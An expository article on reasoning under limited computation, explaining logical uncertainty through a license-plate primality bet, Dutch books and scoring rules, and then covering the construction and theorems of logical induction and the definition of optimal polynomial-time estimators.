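# Optimal polynomial-time estimators and other formalisms for belief under limited computation

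## Uncertainty about questions that more computing would settle

An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an algorithm that gives a probability, or an expected value, for the answer to a mathematical question when computing the answer would take too long. Kosoy and Appel introduced the idea in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). Roughly, an estimator is optimal if no other efficient algorithm makes noticeably smaller errors on average. Another formalism for belief under limited computation is logical induction, in which a reasoner's probabilities are prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

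These formalisms deal with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what a person already knows but that they have not computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program a person knows. The person may be unsure of the output because a coin toss they did not see determined the input, in which case they need to look at the coin. They may also know the input but be unsure of the output because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and they have not done the calculation, in which case they only need to think for longer.

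### A bet on a license plate

Kosoy and Appel start from a wager. A car goes by with the plate number 7614829. A friend, plainly guessing, bets that the number is composite and offers 10 to 1, so that the friend pays ten units if it is prime and collects one if it is not. Neither person can factor a seven-digit number in their head, but some arithmetic is within reach. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near a large N is prime, and 1/ln(7614829) is about 0.063. The number is odd, which doubles its chances, since half of all numbers are even and none of those except 2 is prime. It is not divisible by 3, which removes a third of the field and multiplies the chance by 3/2. It is not divisible by 5 either, for a factor of 5/4. So

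0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24.

Kosoy and Appel round to 0.06 at the first step and get 22%. The bet breaks even at a probability of 1/11, or 9%, so it is worth taking, with an expected gain of about 1.6 units for each unit staked. It loses, because 7614829 is the composite number 271 × 28099.

Despite the loss, 24% was a sound estimate. About 24% of the numbers around that size that pass the same three checks are prime, and someone who took the bet on all of them would come out well ahead. Further trial division would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction for a long while. The number is not divisible by 7, which raises the estimate to 28%. Someone who kept testing primes in order would have reached a little over 60% just before trying 271, which divides the number and so reduces the estimate to zero.

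### Why standard probability theory answers 0 or 1

If a probability is a long-run frequency, the probability that 7614829 is prime can only be 0 or 1, because the number is prime either every time one checks or never. The Bayesian view, on which a probability is a degree of confidence, also leaves no room for uncertainty here in its standard form. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, by Lopez-Wild, lists two norms that most Bayesians accept. One's beliefs should form a probability function, and on learning A one should move to probabilities conditional on A. The first norm alone rules out the uncertainty, because under any probability function, if A implies B then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then every consistent state of affairs in which 1 + 1 = 2 is also one in which that digit is a 7, so the first claim implies the second. A perfect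 Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, and likewise as sure that 7614829 is composite. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for this requirement to give probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one knows.

Some of them defend it as an ideal. Jennifer Carr, whose 2022 paper Lopez-Wild discusses, argues that any theory of rationality for limited reasoners must separate limitations that count as an excuse, such as a small memory, from those that don't, such as delusional reasoning, and that only convention settles which are which. David Thorstad replied in 2024 that the fixed features of a reasoner's cognitive architecture settle it. Lopez-Wild's own proposal is to hold reasoners only to norms that a Turing machine could satisfy, with no limit on time or memory. This doesn't help with the license plate, since a Turing machine can factor any number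 if it runs for long enough. An account of the wager has to limit the number of computing steps, and where to set that limit is perhaps a convention of the sort Carr has in mind.

The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if 7614829 is prime for 24 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is composite for 60 cents. A bookmaker can buy both for 84 cents, and since one of them must pay $1, the reasoner is certain to lose 16 cents. Raising the second price to 76 cents prevents that loss, but a bookmaker who has tried dividing by 271 can still sell the reasoner the first ticket for 24 cents, knowing that it will never pay. This is also a Dutch book in Bruno de Finetti's version of the argument, because the ticket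 pays in no consistent state of affairs. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Ellery Eells's 1990 objection that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Eells, and Ian Hacking in 1967, wanted a weaker condition. Logical induction provides one by considering only bookmakers whose strategies can be generated by a polynomial-time program.

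### Scoring a probability

One can also judge probabilities by scoring them when the answers come in. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the truth value, 1 or 0, and lower is better. On 7614829 the estimate of 24% scores 0.24², or about 0.058. One score means little, and a flat "0%" would have done better on this plate. Over many numbers it would not. If a fraction p of them are prime and a forecaster announces q every time, the average score is

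p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest at q = p. With p = 0.24, announcing 0.24 gives an average of 0.182, announcing 0 gives 0.24, and announcing 0.5 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when, as here, a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability they actually hold. Plenty of reasonable-looking penalties fail this. The plain absolute difference would average 0.365 for the honest forecaster and only 0.24 for the one who always announces 0, so it pays people to round their doubts away. Kosoy and Appel measure their estimators by squared error, which also works for quantities that take values other than 0 and 1.

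The term p(1 − p), here 0.182, is the part of the error that comes from not knowing which numbers are prime. A competing estimator that can tell whether some of the numbers are prime in the time allowed will score below 0.182. So whether 24% is a good estimate depends on what can be computed in that time, and stating this exactly requires some vocabulary from complexity theory.

### The terms from complexity theory

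An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes stays below a fixed power of some size parameter k, such as the number of digits in the input. Trial division does not, because it may have to try every prime up to the square root of the number. That is about 400 primes for the license plate, and every two extra digits make the range to search ten times longer. But there are better methods, and in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a primality test that runs in polynomial time. The wager is therefore a good model of a person doing sums in their head, but not of efficient algorithms in general. When k is large, an efficient estimator of primality can get the answer right without using probabilities, so the theory needs questions that stay hard even then.

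It also needs many questions, since the averages above only make sense over many numbers. An average-case problem consists of a function and, for each size k, a probability distribution over its inputs. Kosoy and Appel's version, the distributional estimation problem, allows any bounded real-valued function. One example is whether a random k-digit number is prime. The right probability also depends on the distribution. If the numbers are products of two primes, it is always 0. Errors are also functions of k, and an error is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it eventually falls below 1/k^c. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k^100 is not.

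Some algorithms receive advice, a short string that depends only on the size of the problem and may be hard or even impossible to compute. Algorithms that receive no advice are called uniform. For example, suppose the only question of size k is whether the k-th program on some list ever halts. No uniform algorithm answers this correctly for every k, but an algorithm with one bit of advice can, because the bit can be the answer. Kosoy and Appel concede that algorithms with advice are not entirely realistic. They suggest thinking of the advice, where it is computable, as the result of a slow calculation done beforehand that lets the algorithm respond quickly later.

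The questions that stay hard come from cryptography. A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplication of two large primes is the usual candidate. A hard-core predicate is a bit of the input x that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by chance. If f never sends two inputs to the same output, then f(x) determines the bit, so a Bayesian with unlimited time would give it probability 0 or 1, while an efficient reasoner can do no noticeably better than 1/2. Pseudorandom sequences extend this to long strings. A short random seed determines the whole sequence, but no efficient test can tell it from coin flips noticeably better than by chance. In such cases, lack of time has the same effect on the best available probability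 as lack of information has in ordinary statistics.

All of this assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported that this question was still unsettled at the end of November 2026, though most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Belief in P ≠ NP is itself a case of logical uncertainty, and at least one expert has put numbers on it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that he had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. He raised it to 96% when the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue.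 Neither change depended on a fact about the physical world, and standard probability theory does not account for such changes.

### Questions that may never be settled

A bet on 7614829 can be settled in a known time, by testing the number. Kosoy and Appel contrast it with a bet on the sentence "there are no odd perfect numbers". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) If an odd perfect number exists, a search through the odd numbers will find it, but we can't know in advance when. If none exists, the search never ends, and only a proof could settle the bet. There may be no proof, and we can't know in advance how long it would take to find one. Kosoy and Appel add that to accept a proof as final, we have to be completely certain that the axioms behind it are consistent.

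The Riemann hypothesis used to be the standard example of such a conjecture, and Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with it. It had been unproved since 1859 when Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, in 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that the statement and proof were correct. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. A bet on the hypothesis should now pay out, but Kosoy and Appel's condition about the axioms still applies.

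The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it, so more computing would not settle it and a bet for or against it would never pay out. One could still give it a probability, as a guess at what a better set of axioms would imply, but the guess could not be scored. Kosoy and Appel avoid this problem by working with functions that have a definite value for each question in the distribution. Logical induction assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including those that can be neither proved nor refuted.

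### Earlier attempts to put probabilities on sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience back to I. J. Good in 1950. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. He also required that belief in a general law approach certainty as the reasoner confirms more of its instances, with every instance confirmed in the limit. In 2012 Abram Demski sought a positive probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution with many attractive properties in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it. More generally, no belief state that a computer can approach can simultaneously satisfy Gaifman's requirement, avoid extreme confidence without proof, and be even weakly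 coherent. Garrabrant's Benford test, from *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), sets a more modest target. It concerns the first digits of the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where each extra arrow iterates the operation before it: 27, then 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion), then a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. Calculating these digits soon becomes infeasible. A quick method for assigning probabilities passes the test if the probability it gives to a first digit of 1 converges to log₁₀ 2, about 30.1%, the frequency given by Benford's law. The paper also gives an algorithm that passes a general version of the test, for any similar sequence of sentences whose truth values look like independent flips of a biased coin.

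### What to ask of a guarantee

Later formalisms give stronger guarantees than this, but the guarantees are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. First, they compare an estimator with different classes of competitors. No method that checks only for factors of 2, 3 and 5 can beat the 24% estimate, but a method that tries more divisors can. Competitors that receive advice are harder to match than uniform ones. Second, the guarantees cover different kinds of questions. Some cover random draws from a fixed distribution, where bad estimates on rare inputs add little to the expected error. Others cover a list of sentences that someone has chosen and that arrive one at a time. Third, they allow different amounts of error. Requiring a negligible error is much stricter than requiring one that shrinks like 1/k, and some theorems show only that the error tends to zero.

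Garrabrant and colleagues state that the properties of their algorithm hold either in the limit or asymptotically with poor bounds on convergence. Kosoy and Appel's error term also vanishes as k grows, but it sets no particular limit on the error at seven digits.

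## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction keeps the bookmaker of the Dutch book argument but limits the bookmaker's computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who each day posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language and must buy or sell shares at those prices. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

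### The definitions

The reasoner learns mathematics from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ …. The set Dₙ contains the theorems known by day n. In the standard example, these are all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ …, each of which gives every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1.

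A trading strategy for day n is a set of orders, such as "buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 shares of ψ". If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, these orders cost 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = $0.60, which the strategy records as cash paid out. The number of shares can depend on all prices through day n, but only through a continuous formula built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by a number close to zero. For example, a strategy can profit without any information about φ by comparing the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one in proportion to the gap.

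Continuity matters because the prices depend on the orders and the orders depend on the prices. Consider a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Gödel's diagonal method can construct such sentences. A trader allowed to buy χ below 50 cents and sell it otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must have a price in between at which it does neither.

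A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficient if an algorithm can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

To value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the trader's cash plus the value of its shares in world W after n days of trading. The trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

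{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem enters the deductive process on day 10, then by the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that are worth nothing in some plausible world. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is 0.50 × n dollars ahead. The trader's gains grow without limit, although it never risked more than $4.50.

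A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ can be proved. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5, and once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The definition also makes exploitation easier by counting gains in the most favourable plausible world, even if the trader never collects them. Some of the results below depend on this.

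A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is a logical inductor over the deductive process. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

### Constructing a logical inductor

The algorithm withstands infinitely many traders by combining them into one trader and choosing prices at which that trader can never gain more than $1.

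The construction starts with a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each active pair's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and substitutes "no trade" if the program doesn't output a valid strategy. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The k-th trader starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

Some of these traders would lose unlimited amounts, which could cancel another trader's gains. So the algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. It scales down any order that could take a copy's net worth below −b in a plausible world, and it stops a copy whose original strategy has already lost b dollars in such a world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so its copies with large enough budgets trade as it does.

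The combined trader is the sum of all the copies, with weight 2^(−k−b) for trader k with budget b. Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If one copy's gains are unbounded, so is its weighted share of the total, and the other copies can reduce that total by at most $2. Therefore, if any efficient trader exploits the market, so does the combined trader.

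The last step is to find prices for day n, using a rule that adjusts any proposed prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the proposed prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), stopping at 0 and 1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. These prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the day's trades gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The combined trader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

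For a simple case, suppose that only two traders care about φ. At price p, trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares (selling if this is negative) and trader 2 orders 0.3 − p. All the copies of trader k together have weight 2^(−k), so while no budget runs out the combined order is

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p),

which is zero at p = 0.70. The price is a weighted average of the two opinions. Over many such sentences, the trader that is wrong more often uses up its smaller budgets, and prices move towards the other trader's opinion.

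Logical induction had precedents. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster predicts observations by choosing each probability so that a known, continuous betting strategy gains nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their method to a 2012 algorithm by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that learns to bet on events through a prediction market. Kosoy has since used gamblers in a similar way to learn hypotheses that are convex sets of distributions, which a later section covers.

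### Why the prices settle

Suppose the price of a sentence keeps falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60 forever. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is below $0.40 and sell it once the price is above $0.60. It gains at least $0.20 per swing and never has more than $0.40 at risk, without needing to predict when the next swing will come or whether the sentence is true. Its gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices cannot behave like this. Every price must therefore converge, because a price that did not would keep crossing some pair of rational numbers, and some efficient trader uses that pair as its thresholds.

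In the full proof, the strategy has to be continuous, so the trader begins buying at 0.45 and reaches a full share only at 0.40, and it sells gradually between 0.55 and 0.60. It still makes at least 0.10 per swing. It also never holds more than one share, which limits its possible losses. A trader that bought 10 shares on one swing, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the next would profit each time, but it would not count as exploiting the market, because its possible losses would have no limit.

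The limiting prices, P∞, obey the laws of probability. The limiting price of a theorem must be 1, because if it settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear in the deductive process and then buy a share every day for a guaranteed gain of 5 cents. Similar trades force the price of every refutable sentence to 0, and force the price of "φ or ψ" to equal the price of φ plus the price of ψ when φ and ψ exclude each other.

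The theorems about prices on day n, long before the proofs arrive, are more important than these limits. Demski's 2012 algorithm also has coherent limits. Being right about theorems in the end is even easier, since a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof and then switch to 1.

### What the prices reflect before proofs arrive

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ … be theorems, and suppose that an algorithm can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proofs take much longer to find. Suppose, for example, that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes an enormous time to run, and that no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. For all large n, the price of this sentence is near $1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying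 such sentences at 90 cents, one at a time, and gain 10 cents whenever a proof arrived. The prices of "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" must also approach a total of $1, even if no one can yet tell which is right.

Other sequences mix true and false sentences in a way that no efficient method can predict. Let φₙ be the claim that the A(n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7, where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that these digits are soon out of reach. To state the theorem, write [φ] for 1 if φ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Consider weights w₁, w₂, w₃ … between 0 and 1 that have an infinite total and that efficient trading strategies can compute from the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for all such weights,

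(w₁[φ₁] + … + wₙ[φₙ]) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

tends to p. In other words, no efficient way of picking out sentences finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest. The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) then tends to p, provided that an efficient algorithm can write the sentences and that each has a proof or a refutation. If those digits of π are as patternless as they seem, the price tends to 10 cents. The Benford test asks for the same kind of behaviour.

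Even if we don't assume that the sentences are pseudorandom, a weaker guarantee called unbiasedness holds. For any sequence of decidable sentences and any weights that an efficient algorithm can generate, the weighted average of Pᵢ(φᵢ) − [φᵢ] comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. For example, if the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, its limit must be about 80%.

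The average bias may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block are true if a certain inaccessible digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. The right price for each is 50 cents. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences so far have been true, and a reasoner who said 50% every time looks badly calibrated. The average bias does converge to 0 if the weights pick out sentences far enough apart that there is time to compute each answer before the next one is due.

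Some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation. The non-dogmatism theorem is that P∞(φ) is greater than 0 unless the theory refutes φ, and less than 1 unless the theory proves it. To see why, suppose the price of an irrefutable φ tended to 0. A trader could buy one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, and so on, spending less than $1 in all. There is always a plausible world in which φ is true and every share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market even if no share ever paid out. In a more exact version of the theorem, the limiting price of an irrefutable φ is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that outputs φ and C is a constant.

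If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of that sentence. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "there is no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. Logical inductors therefore do not meet Gaifman's requirement about general laws, because they can become certain of every instance of a law without becoming certain of the law itself.

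Sentences can describe computer programs, so they can also describe the market's own prices. If χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, then that price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on.

The theorem on self-trust compares prices on day n with prices on a later day f(n), where f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). Let p₁, p₂, p₃ … be probabilities that efficient strategies can compute from the market's prices. Let Iₙ be a quantity that is 0 if the later price of φₙ is at most pₙ, and that rises in a straight line to 1 over a short range above pₙ. Write Eₙ for the expected value implied by the prices on day n. Then

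Eₙ([φₙ] × Iₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ) − εₙ,

where εₙ tends to 0. Here [φₙ] stands for the truth value of φₙ, and an efficient algorithm must be able to write φₙ. Roughly, if the reasoner learned today that they would later think φ at least 95% likely, they would think it at least 95% likely now. The gradual rise in Iₙ matters because of paradoxical sentences. If φ is true exactly when its later price is below 50 cents, then someone who learns that the price will be exactly 50 cents should conclude that φ is false.

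A further theorem shows that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. The definition therefore requires little of the prices on any particular day. One could set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on each of the first million days, and it would still be a logical inductor.

### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries rational prices. In any order, the search makes the algorithm far too slow for practical use.

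No logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can compute its prices in polynomial time, so it has to be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it. This follows from two of the theorems above. If an algorithm could compute the price of the paradoxical sentence χₙ on day n in polynomial time, it could also determine whether χₙ is true and write down whichever of χₙ and its negation is a theorem. The prices of theorems written down this efficiently would have to tend to $1, but the price of χₙ tends to 80 cents and that of its negation to 20 cents. The same construction works with weaker traders, such as those limited to linear time, but the resulting market has weaker guarantees.

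Prices can also resist stronger traders if one is willing to wait longer for them. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* gives a short argument that the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2^n) for each n) resist even traders that take exponential time in n. The day numbers grow so quickly that exponential time in n is less than polynomial time in the day number.

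Extra computing time can still make a permanent difference to the prices on day n. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* takes a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic and sentences φₙ, each of which is true exactly if that inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. The inductor's day-n prices for φₙ tend to 50 cents. A second logical inductor, built to resist traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices, prices the true sentences near $1 and the false ones near $0. The average of the two markets is therefore near 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones. A trader can tell from that average whether each sentence is true and gain about 25 cents each time, so the average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor.

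### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism is that the guarantees include no time bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for a logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic, no computable function can take any theorem and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, and return a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. With such a function, a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever below a threshold after the day given for it. If the sentence is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so the price must fail this check for some threshold. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory.

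Critics have argued that this makes the criterion a poor guide to practical methods. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after the first 3↑↑↑3 on its list, no one would live to see a difference in its prices, but the proof that it satisfies the criterion would no longer work. The order of the list is also arbitrary, so useless traders could fill the early places. One critic compared this to solving an equation by trying every rational number in turn, which eventually gets arbitrarily close to a solution but is not a sensible method.

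Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that this one is valuable because it shows that the properties are possible at all. Some slowness is also unavoidable, because no method can tell two patterns apart before they first differ. Traders could be listed in order of program length, so that simple patterns count for more. Kosoy also pointed out that constructions of this kind limit how much each trader can win.

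In the 2016 algorithm, trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, because the combined trader never gains more than $1 and the other copies never lose more than $2. Suppose the trader that buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60 is tenth on the list. Its copy with a $1 budget can gain at most $6,144, so at 10 cents a swing there can be no more than about 61,000 swings. If the trader is hundredth, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The bound applies to the number of mistakes, not the time they take, and it becomes too large to be useful a short way down the list. The criterion alone guarantees no finite bound, which follows from the theorem about changing finitely many days.

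Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their algorithm cannot focus on a question someone wants answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, adds that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

The limiting prices P∞ are not themselves a logical inductor. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves this for any market whose prices never change. Among 4^m mutually exclusive sentences, at least one must be priced at 4^(−m) or less, so a trader can always find very cheap sentences that might still be true. With m = 10, it can buy 1,024 shares for about a tenth of a cent in total, at less than a ten-thousandth of a cent each. If it does this for every m, it spends no more than about $1, while the value of its shares in the most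 favourable plausible world grows without limit. A changing market can avoid this by raising the price of a sentence when traders start to buy it. But it seems odd that a reasoner who skipped to the final, coherent probabilities would fail a test that the earlier, incoherent ones pass.

Demski found the result puzzling but "far from damning", since logical inductors still come to trust their future prices more than their present ones. Demski also described an unpublished result, proved mostly by Sam Eisenstat, about a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. As Demski recalled it, any method that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one, so the two criteria differ only for prices tailored to a particular deductive process, which amounts to knowing the theorems in advance. On this view, a method should be judged by whether it satisfies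 the criterion for every deductive process, as the 2016 algorithm does.

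## Optimal polynomial-time estimators: the definition and its two forms

An optimal polynomial-time estimator works within the same computational limits as the estimators it is compared with, whereas a logical inductor has to run for longer than the traders it resists. The estimator must have a low average error on randomly drawn questions. Kosoy and Appel define it by describing ordinary conditional expectation without mentioning conditional probability, then changing which functions are available for making the estimate.

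### The best guess from partial information

Suppose someone draws x from a probability distribution D and reveals only m(x), a partial description of x. The standard estimate of a quantity f(x) is its expected value given m(x). For example, let x be a whole number from 1 to 20, all equally likely, let m(x) be whether x is odd or even, and let f(x) be 1 if x is prime and 0 if it is not. Seven of the ten odd numbers and one of the ten even numbers are prime, so the estimate is 0.7 if x is odd and 0.1 if x is even.

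There is another way to pick out these two values. Anyone who sees only m(x) must give an estimate Q(x) that is a function of m(x), which here means one value for all odd numbers and one for all even numbers. Of all such functions, the conditional expectation has the smallest mean squared error, E[(Q(x) − f(x))²], where E is the average over draws from D. In the example this error is

½ × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15.

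Someone who ignored m(x) and always announced the overall frequency of primes, 0.4, would have an error of 0.24.

This description also works when a person sees all of x, as in the license-plate bet, but has limited time to think about it. We just replace "function of m(x)" with "function of x that an efficient algorithm can compute". The best estimates still depend on D. For numbers from 1 to 100, someone with time only to check whether x is odd should say 0.48 for odd numbers and 0.02 for even ones.

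This replacement causes a difficulty because every function on a fixed, finite set of questions is easy to compute, since a program can contain a table of all the answers. Efficiency is only meaningful when the questions keep getting larger, so the definition must use a sequence of distributions and describe what happens in the limit.

### Questions, random bits and advice

In a distributional estimation problem (D, f), the questions are finite strings of 0s and 1s. D gives their distribution for each value of a size parameter K, and the bounded function f gives the true answers, which don't depend on K. K can be a single number k or a list of numbers. Kosoy and Appel often use two, one for the complexity of the question and one for the amount of computing available to estimate the answer.

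An estimator is an algorithm that receives the size, the question, some random bits and an advice string. Its running time must stay below a polynomial in K. To limit the other two resources, Kosoy and Appel use growth spaces. A growth space is a set Γ of functions from sizes to whole numbers that meets four conditions:

- it contains the zero function;
- it contains the sum of any two of its members;
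- it contains every function that is nowhere larger than one of its members;
- each of its members is at most some polynomial.

The main examples of growth spaces are the zero function alone, all bounded functions, all functions below a multiple of log k, and all functions below a polynomial. The condition on sums lets one algorithm run two others and use the resources of both. A pair of growth spaces, one for random bits and one for advice, determines which algorithms may compete. With polynomially many random bits and no advice, the competitors are ordinary randomised algorithms.

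The number of random bits must be easy to compute from the size and the advice. Without this rule, an algorithm could request an even number of bits if the k-th program on some list halts and an odd number if it doesn't, then determine the answer from the length of the string it received.

Advice is at least as useful as randomness. At each size, some sequence of coin tosses gives an error no larger than the average over all sequences, and the advice can contain that sequence. An estimator that matches every rival with a given number of advice bits therefore also matches every rival with that many extra random bits.

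A constant amount of advice, however, gives rivals no advantage over an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice. Suppose a rival may receive up to three bits. There are 15 such strings, counting the empty one, and fixing any one of them turns the rival into an algorithm without advice, which the estimator matches to within a small error. The sum of 15 small errors is still small, so the estimator also matches a rival that switches between the strings from one size to the next. But in cases like the halting example, one bit of advice gives the whole answer, which is why some problems have no optimal estimator without advice, as a later section explains.

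### How much error is acceptable

No efficient estimator for a hard problem can have the smallest error at every size, because another estimator can store the answers to all questions up to, say, 50 digits and still run in polynomial time. The definition therefore allows an estimator to do worse than another by a small amount ε(K), where ε must belong to a fall space. A fall space is a set F of bounded, non-negative functions that count as small. It must contain the sum of any two of its members and every non-negative function that is nowhere larger than one of them. It must also contain 2^(−h(K)) for some polynomial h, so that rounding an estimator's outputs to h(K) binary digits adds only a small error.

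The negligible functions form one fall space, and the functions that are at most a constant multiple of 1/k form another. The conditions on a fall space don't require its members to shrink. The set of all bounded functions satisfies them, and with that choice every bounded estimator would be optimal. Calling an estimator optimal is therefore nearly meaningless without naming the fall space.

Kosoy and Appel's existence theorems use a less familiar fall space, for problems with one parameter j for the question and another, k, for computing resources. A bounded function ε(j, k) belongs to it if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every j,

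ε(j, 2)/(2 log 2) + ε(j, 3)/(3 log 3) + ε(j, 4)/(4 log 4) + … ≤ M log log p(j).

The weights 1/(k log k) sum to infinity, so an error above 1% for every k would exceed the limit. At a fixed j, an error that shrinks like 1/log k is acceptable, but one that shrinks like 1/log log k is too slow. The error may be large at scattered values of k because the limit applies only to the weighted total.

### The definition

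Let P be an estimator with bounded outputs that keeps to the limits Γ. It is an F(Γ)-optimal estimator for (D, f) if, for every rival Q that keeps to the same limits, there is a function ε in F such that

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(K)

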